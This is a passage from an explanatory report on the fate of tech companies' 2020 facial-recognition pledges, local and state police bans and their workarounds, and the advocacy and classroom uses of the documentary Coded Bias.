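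Commercial interest mattered too. A national law would bind Microsoft's competitors as well, and Smith said it would not serve the country if responsible companies left the market to firms "not prepared to take a stand". But the announcement carried some political risk. Richard Grenell, until recently the acting director of national intelligence, said in a post that Microsoft should lose its federal contracts over it, and President Trump shared the post.

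### What became of the promises

No federal law was passed during Amazon's one-year moratorium on police use. On 18 May 2021 the company extended the moratorium indefinitely, ACLU (2021) reported. According to Computer Weekly, Amazon gave no explanation.

Amazon's moratorium is still in place, but its wording is narrower. Under the service terms of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, as updated in May 2026, it covers police departments' use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature" in criminal investigations. Police may use the feature to look for missing persons. The moratorium does not cover Rekognition's other functions, including the gender classification that Raji and Buolamwini had audited.

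Another clause sets conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match. The agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. Except in an emergency, it also needs a warrant or other independent review before keeping a particular person under sustained surveillance. These conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium covered all law enforcement, so Amazon evidently distinguishes police departments from other agencies. It offers an FBI statement as a model of public disclosure.

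The FBI is a Rekognition customer, or was becoming one. In January 2024 FedScoop found an FBI project called Tyr in the Justice Department's inventory of AI uses, listed as in its "initiation" phase. The entry did not mention facial recognition, which is one of several things Rekognition can do with images and video. Neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the FBI was using Rekognition on faces.

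Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a British employment case that the company had broken its moratorium by supplying Rekognition to UK police, who had run it against millions of mugshots. Amazon denied this. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reported the dispute in June 2024 and described Forrest's documents as unverified. Outsiders can check little about Amazon's compliance because the company wrote the moratorium and also interprets and enforces it.

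Microsoft has tightened its rules. It began requiring customers to apply for access to facial recognition and state their intended use, as announced in its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. In May 2024 it specified that American police could not get facial recognition through its Azure OpenAI service either, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI customers forbids facial recognition "by or for" any state or local police department in the United States, so a contractor cannot run searches on a department's behalf. The code also forbids police anywhere to use live facial recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. The rule on American police still does not cover federal agencies. They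 would need Microsoft's approval, as other customers do, but the company's position is in effect still the one Smith took in 2020, when he refused to commit himself.

IBM's promise had the largest loophole. In March 2021 its vice president for government affairs, Christopher Padilla, urged Congress to pass the policing bill named after Floyd and linked to Krishna's letter. Two years later *The Verge* and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, revealed that IBM had won a roughly $70 million contract to build a biometrics system for the UK Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the system was not general-purpose and could not be used for mass surveillance. IBM probably kept to the letter of its promise, but few people who read the headlines in 2020 would have expected it to build a police face-matching system.

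Other vendors made no promises. Raji named NEC, a large Japanese supplier, and Clearview AI, which built its gallery by copying photographs from the internet. Such firms are hard for outsiders to audit because they offer no public version of their product to test. She also said that companies fix what an auditor measures and little else. *Saving Face*, a follow-up paper she wrote with colleagues, found that firms had not improved on tasks outside the original audit. She concluded that only regulation could reach the whole industry, and said that she would "never rely on corporate self-regulation". American police kept buying from firms that had made no promises, and most of the known wrongful arrests came to light after June 2020.

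### San Francisco's ordinance

A city can decide what technology its own police may use, whichever company sells it. On 14 May 2019, San Francisco's supervisors voted eight to one for an ordinance that requires city departments to get the board's approval before they acquire surveillance technology, such as licence plate readers. The ordinance bans facial recognition, so departments may not obtain, keep, access or use it, or use information that somebody else has obtained with it.

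The ordinance binds only the city government. Shops, landlords, residents and federal agencies, including those that run airport security, can still use facial recognition. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves for investigations if they certify in writing that they need a technology. The police do not break the law if another agency sends them a match they did not request, but they must record it.

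At first the ordinance also unintentionally covered city employees' phones that unlocked by recognising the owner's face, and in December 2019 the supervisors had to amend it to allow them. Anyone drafting a ban on a technology, instead of on particular uses of it, is likely to have the same problem.

Somerville, near Boston, passed its own ban in June 2019. Oakland followed in July, Berkeley in October and Cambridge, the home of MIT, in January 2020.

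### Boston and Massachusetts

In October 2019, Buolamwini testified in Massachusetts in support of two bills for a statewide moratorium on government use of face surveillance. She repeated the five main points she had made to Congress that spring, but went further by warning legislators against writing rules only for software that identifies people. IBM had reportedly given New York's police tools to search video by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair, which an officer could use for racial profiling without learning anyone's name. Facebook had applied to patent a system that would tell shops how trustworthy a customer was, based on that person's social media activity.

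On 9 June 2020, the day after IBM's letter, Buolamwini (2020), in *Oral Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, urged Boston's city council to ban government use of face surveillance "even if error rates improve", because of the capacity for abuse and the lack of oversight. She still presented evidence of error, describing a Brown University student whom Sri Lankan authorities had wrongly named as a suspect in the 2019 Easter bombings. The police corrected the mistake, but the student received death threats. Eight months earlier, Buolamwini had wanted only a halt until suitable rules were in place. The change may partly reflect the proposals each body was considering, but by June 2020 she was relying on the argument about abuse of power.

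The council voted unanimously for the ban on 24 June. Boston's officials may not use face surveillance or ask anyone else to run a search for them, though they may use evidence about a specific crime that another agency produced without being asked. The police barely opposed the ban. Commissioner William Gross told the same hearing that the department did not use the technology and that he did not want it until it was fully accurate, adding that as an African American he could be misidentified too. San Francisco's police had also said they were not using it when their city acted, so these bans, like Microsoft's pledge, mostly prevented future use.

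Massachusetts adopted weaker limits than its cities had. In December 2020 the legislature passed a police reform bill that would have barred nearly all police use of facial recognition, but Governor Charlie Baker sent it back. Under the compromise he signed, police need a court order for most searches and must send them through the state police, the FBI or the registry of motor vehicles. To get the order, they need only show that the search is relevant to a criminal investigation, a lower standard than a warrant requires. The city bans remained in place.

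### Workarounds and reversals

Police can get around a local ban most easily by asking a neighbouring force to run the search. In June 2020 Raji told Radical AI's hosts that departments in Californian cities with bans, such as Oakland, still had access through databases they shared with other counties. *The Washington Post* found more examples in 2024. San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches since the ban. The department said none produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which had restricted the technology in 2020, had received results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times. San Francisco's ordinance forbids using the results as well as the software, so the weakness there was enforcement.

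By the end of 2021, about two dozen state and local governments had restricted police use of facial recognition in some way, by Reuters' count. No public body keeps a register, and later totals depend on whether they include partial limits. Lawmakers have also openly reversed some limits. California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023. In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved a measure that lets police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before the city's Board of Supervisors has to approve it.

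Virginia reversed itself fastest. From July 2021 its local police could not use facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A year later a new law let them use it for specified purposes, but not for live tracking, and a match alone could not justify an arrest. The software must also find at least 98% of true matches in NIST's tests, which limits missed matches but not false ones.

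New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again in July 2022 for violent crime investigations. The mayor and the police had argued that murders were rising, the force was short of officers, and detectives with footage of a suspect were losing leads. *Politico* examined records from roughly the first year of renewed use and found 19 requests and one arrest. These are too few cases to show that the software is useless, but they suggest that the ban had not prevented many arrests.

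Meanwhile, officers were getting far more help from a system the council had never approved. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, ran live facial recognition on more than 200 cameras around the city and sent alerts to officers' phones when a face matched its watchlist. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that the alerts had run for about two years and contributed to dozens of arrests. The 2022 ordinance allowed searches only for specific suspects in violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state centre to check the results, but some of the arrests were for non-violent offences. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the automatic alerts in April 2025, after the newspaper had begun requesting records. City leaders then discussed changing the law to allow them.

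## How was the film used for education and advocacy, and what did that achieve?

Few people had been able to see *Coded Bias* when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their limits. *Coded Bias Screenings* (Algorithmic Justice League, 2020) lists four more showings at Sundance after the premiere on 26 January 2020. The pandemic then pushed most of the release online. The Human Rights Watch Film Festival streamed the film to American audiences on 11 and 12 June, starting on the day Microsoft stated its position.

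The film opened in November 2020 in virtual cinemas, where independent cinemas sold online viewings during lockdown. Sloan Film Summit's *Case Study* (2022) reports that more than 80 took part. A nationwide online preview followed on 18 March 2021, with Kantayya and Buolamwini answering questions (GPB's *Indie Lens Pop-Up* (2021)), and the film premiered on television on PBS on 22 March. Netflix released it worldwide in April 2021 and kept it for four years.

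Netflix probably gave the film by far its largest potential audience, but neither the Sloan case study nor Kantayya's account of the campaign gives viewing figures for Netflix or PBS.

### How the campaign worked

Kantayya's team ran an impact campaign, which uses a documentary to try to change opinion or policy. Kantayya described the campaign in *Beyond Resilience* in 2021 for Firelight Media, which supports filmmakers and had given the campaign a grant. The team held a screening for more than a hundred grassroots groups that worked on data rights and algorithms, then emailed them to ask whether they would host their own screenings and which campaigns they were already running. It advertised those campaigns on the film's website and in a toolkit for viewers, hoping the groups would show the film to their members in return.

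This was a sensible plan for a small film team, since groups such as the ACLU already had lawyers and lobbyists and would keep working after interest in the film faded. But it makes the film's own contribution hard to isolate. If a viewer joined an existing ACLU campaign that went on to win, the ACLU might have won without that viewer.

Coded Bias' *Activist Toolkit* (2020) takes hosts through a screening step by step. The host first requests the film from the team or books it through its educational distributor, Women Make Movies, which quotes a price and asks for two weeks' notice. The host then invites local organisations to be partners and looks for speakers who know about local efforts to change policy. The audience should have at least one chance to act during the event, for example by signing the film's declaration of data rights. The host also puts out a sign-in sheet to write to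 people later about other things they can do, and explains before they sign how their details will be used.

The team recommends that viewers who want to lobby choose a day or week for everyone to call elected officials about one bill. Organisers should hand out phone numbers, addresses and a sample script, and encourage people to contact officials more than once. Petitions should go to someone local whom the signers might sway, such as a police chief. Anyone who wants to speak at a council meeting or budget hearing should prepare a statement of under five minutes, perhaps after watching Buolamwini's testimony to Congress.

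The toolkit also explains how to find out what surveillance technology the local police have. Viewers can check whether the ACLU already has an oversight campaign nearby and, if not, file a public records request. The team calls this a Freedom of Information Act request, although that act covers only federal agencies and a request to a city goes through state law. The toolkit refers beginners to guides to the process and to MuckRock, a website with a database of other people's requests. The advice on requesting records may be the most useful in the toolkit. New Orleans police, for example, suspended their live face alerts only after a newspaper had begun requesting records.

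Another suggestion is to run photographs of local politicians through facial recognition software, as the ACLU did with members of Congress, to see whether it falsely matches any of them. This might well persuade a legislator, but it would be open to the same objections as the ACLU's test.

Kantayya's opening letter in the Coded Bias toolkit also overstates Microsoft's promise of June 2020, leaving out that it covered only American police.

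### The declaration of data rights

Kantayya traces the idea for a declaration to the Human Rights Watch festival, which led her to think of data rights as human rights. She admired the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over data that others hold about them. The United States had no general federal law like it. With the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights in mind, she asked British data-rights lawyers to help her draft a short text that would be "part poetry".

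Coded Bias' *Universal Declaration of Data Rights as Human Rights*, which people can sign, demands that people have the right to see the data others have collected about them, correct or erase it, restrict its sale, and sue if their rights are violated. It also calls for a ban on collecting biometric data without "affirmative consent" and for continuous checks on algorithms for accuracy, bias and potential abuse. Much of this resembles the GDPR, but the declaration goes further on policing, demanding a moratorium on "racially biased and invasive surveillance technologies like facial recognition" for all law enforcement agencies, including the FBI and ICE.

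The team had trouble deciding when that moratorium should end. The toolkit contains three versions of the declaration, probably because somebody left old drafts in the file. In two of them, the moratorium lasts "until there is government oversight". The third, labelled as Buolamwini's revision, has no end point and lets the people decide democratically "if and how" the police may use these tools. The text the team posted online for signature also has no end point, but it lets the people decide only "how" the police may use them.

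The missing "if" affects whether the moratorium could become a ban. Under Buolamwini's wording, voters could decide that police should never have facial recognition. The online wording seems to imply that police will eventually use it in some form, although it would still ban any use that breaches civil rights. In her revision, Buolamwini also removed most references to "citizens", perhaps because many of the people ICE pursues are not citizens.

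Kantayya's team asked its partner organisations to endorse the declaration. The partners she lists include Amnesty International, the ACLU of Massachusetts, Big Brother Watch, the AJL, the racial-justice group Color of Change, and Mijente, a Latino organisation that campaigns against ICE's use of technology. In 2021 she counted more than 800 signatures. In April 2022 the Sloan case study quoted the filmmakers' impact report, which gave the number as "over a hundred thought leaders, organizers and institutions". Both figures could be right if the smaller one leaves out ordinary members of the public, but both come from the campaign.

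Eight hundred signatures is not many for a film that Netflix was showing around the world. It is also impossible to tell from the signatures whether the film changed anyone's mind, since people who attend a screening organised by a civil-liberties group may well have agreed with the declaration already.

### Amnesty's campaign and the plans for Congress

On 17 May 2021 the team launched a social media campaign that used nine statements from the declaration to publicise the work of nine organisations, one per statement. Kantayya also joined Amnesty International for a live Instagram broadcast supporting Ban the Scan, Amnesty's campaign to ban facial recognition in New York. She did not report how many people watched or what they did next. New York's police were still using facial recognition in 2025, so Amnesty had not won its ban by then.

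The team's plans for Congress were more ambitious. In 2020 the team promised in the toolkit to deliver the declaration and its signatures to lawmakers. In 2021 Kantayya wrote that she was working with Color of Change to arrange a screening for the Congressional Black Caucus, and that she hoped to show the film to all the Democrats in Congress and take the declaration to Capitol Hill.

There is no good evidence that any of this happened. Almost a year later, the Sloan Film Summit published passages from the impact report. In them, the filmmakers mention the signatures and their work with Amnesty, but not a congressional screening or a delivery. A campaign would normally advertise such a success, so the plans may not have been carried out, though a small screening may have taken place without publicity.

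Buolamwini could reach policymakers without the film. She had testified to Congress before its premiere, and the Algorithmic Justice League's *Our Library* lists a later briefing on AI and civil rights with Senator Cory Booker, which lawmakers and congressional staff attended.

### The Algorithmic Justice League's own use of the film

The Algorithmic Justice League has used the film separately from Kantayya's team, mainly to bring people into its own work. On its page about the film, the group invites visitors to host a screening, describe their experiences with AI and join its mailing list. It also offers a viewing guide for hosts and a form for reporting harm caused by AI.

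It also directs viewers to Freedom Flyers, a campaign that tells air passengers in the United States they may refuse a face scan at security and have an officer check their identity by hand. Viewers can do this alone on their next trip, unlike most of the suggestions in the film team's toolkit. Because one refusal doesn't stop the scanning of other passengers, the AJL also asks travellers to report how officers treated them. It has published a study of travellers' experiences, *Comply to Fly?*, and urged the Transportation Security Administration to halt the scans as the agency expanded them to more than 430 airports.

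The AJL's largest project with the film was a fifth-anniversary world tour, organised with the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, where Buolamwini was a fellow. Algorithmic Justice League's *Coded Bias 5th Anniversary World Tour* gives three aims: to raise awareness, bring local people into discussions of AI, and collect reports of harm. The tour opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, during an international summit on AI. It then went to a digital-rights conference in Taipei, an AI summit in Kigali, and Oxford, Mississippi, where Buolamwini had gone to elementary school. It reached Oxford, England, in July and Nairobi in October. The last screening listed was at MIT on 15 December (MIT Media Lab's *Coded Bias World Tour at MIT* (2025)).

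In the Institute for Ethics in AI's podcast *Connecting global conversations on ethical AI* (2026), recorded in Nairobi, Buolamwini linked the tour to the film's departure from Netflix in April 2025. She wanted to keep the discussion going without relying on any one distributor. The tour had started two months before the film left, so either she expected the departure or this became a reason later.

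Her host in Nairobi was Angela Oduor Lungati, who runs Ushahidi, a non-profit that makes software for gathering reports from the public during crises and elections. Lungati wanted to use AI to sort those reports faster but had found that existing tools didn't support some local languages and often missed the context. Her problem has little to do with police cameras, but the tour set out to hear local concerns like it, so it would be unfair to judge the tour by whether any country changed its laws on facial recognition.

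Buolamwini and two colleagues closed the tour with an online finale on 27 February 2026, at which the AJL gave an award and $5,000 to Megan Garcia, who has campaigned against dangerous chatbots since the death of her son Sewell. Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini Concludes Global ‘Coded Bias’ World Tour* (2026) announced that the tour had covered seven cities and six continents. The stops listed above make seven cities, counting MIT as Boston, but they are on only four continents. The AJL had listed Brazil as an upcoming stop, and an Australian university screened the film in July 2025, apparently on its own initiative (University of Adelaide's *AIML Connect Fridays* (2025)). Counting both would bring the total to six continents.

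People can now buy or rent the film from Apple TV, YouTube, Prime Video and Google Play. The AJL planned a masquerade in Boston on 14 November 2026 for its own tenth anniversary.

### In the classroom

Kantayya hoped that education, as well as petitions, would bring change. "I really think that literacy is the spark," she told an online audience in May 2021 (WPI's *Spring Science Week Featured Discussion on Documentary, 'Coded Bias'* (2021)). Teachers asked to show the film so often that her team began designing a free curriculum with a student-run institute at North Central University in Minnesota. Other educators made their own materials. Rutgers University's *A Ready-to-Use Facilitation Resource for CS Informal Learning & Discussion*, for example, offers discussion questions for particular moments when a teacher can pause the film.

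The film team's *Educational Discussion Guide* (Kantayya, 2020) explains clearly that people use "facial recognition" as a catch-all for several different tasks. But some of its figures are wrong or misleading, so teachers need to use it carefully. It gives error rates of up to 37% for darker-skinned women in the first audit, although Buolamwini and Gebru's highest figure was 34.7%. It quotes NIST correctly on false positives, then restates the result as though it covered errors of every kind. It also cites the figure of more than 90% from British police trials without explaining that this is a share of alerts, not of people scanned.

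The best evidence about what viewers learned comes from a study of high-school students in an English class, summarised in UC Davis' *New Study Calls for a More Critical Approach to AI Education*. Jennifer Higgs, an education professor, and co-authors at three high schools had the students watch *Coded Bias* and then discuss facial recognition, surveillance and bias in small groups. Some students recalled giving friends their fingerprints so they could unlock each other's phones, which had seemed harmless at the time. The others then asked why companies present biometrics as a convenience. Higgs and her colleagues found that, as the students talked, they stopped seeing AI as a mystery and began to see it as a product of social choices and power.

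The students evidently learned something, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the film. They watched it as part of a longer unit, and the researchers credit much of the learning to the conversations, adding that teachers could use journalism or a school's own technology policy instead of the film. Measuring the film's contribution would require a second class that had the same discussions without watching it. The university's summary mentions no such class, and it does not report whether any students later refused a scan, signed a petition or wrote to a legislator.

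The Algorithmic Justice League says its work as a whole has "educated millions of individuals" about the harms of AI, but it does not explain how it arrived at that number. Buolamwini's most concrete example of public education helping a campaign involves the Brooklyn tenants and predates the film's release. When she visited them, they told her they had used the explanatory material on her website to explain the dispute with their landlord to older neighbours.
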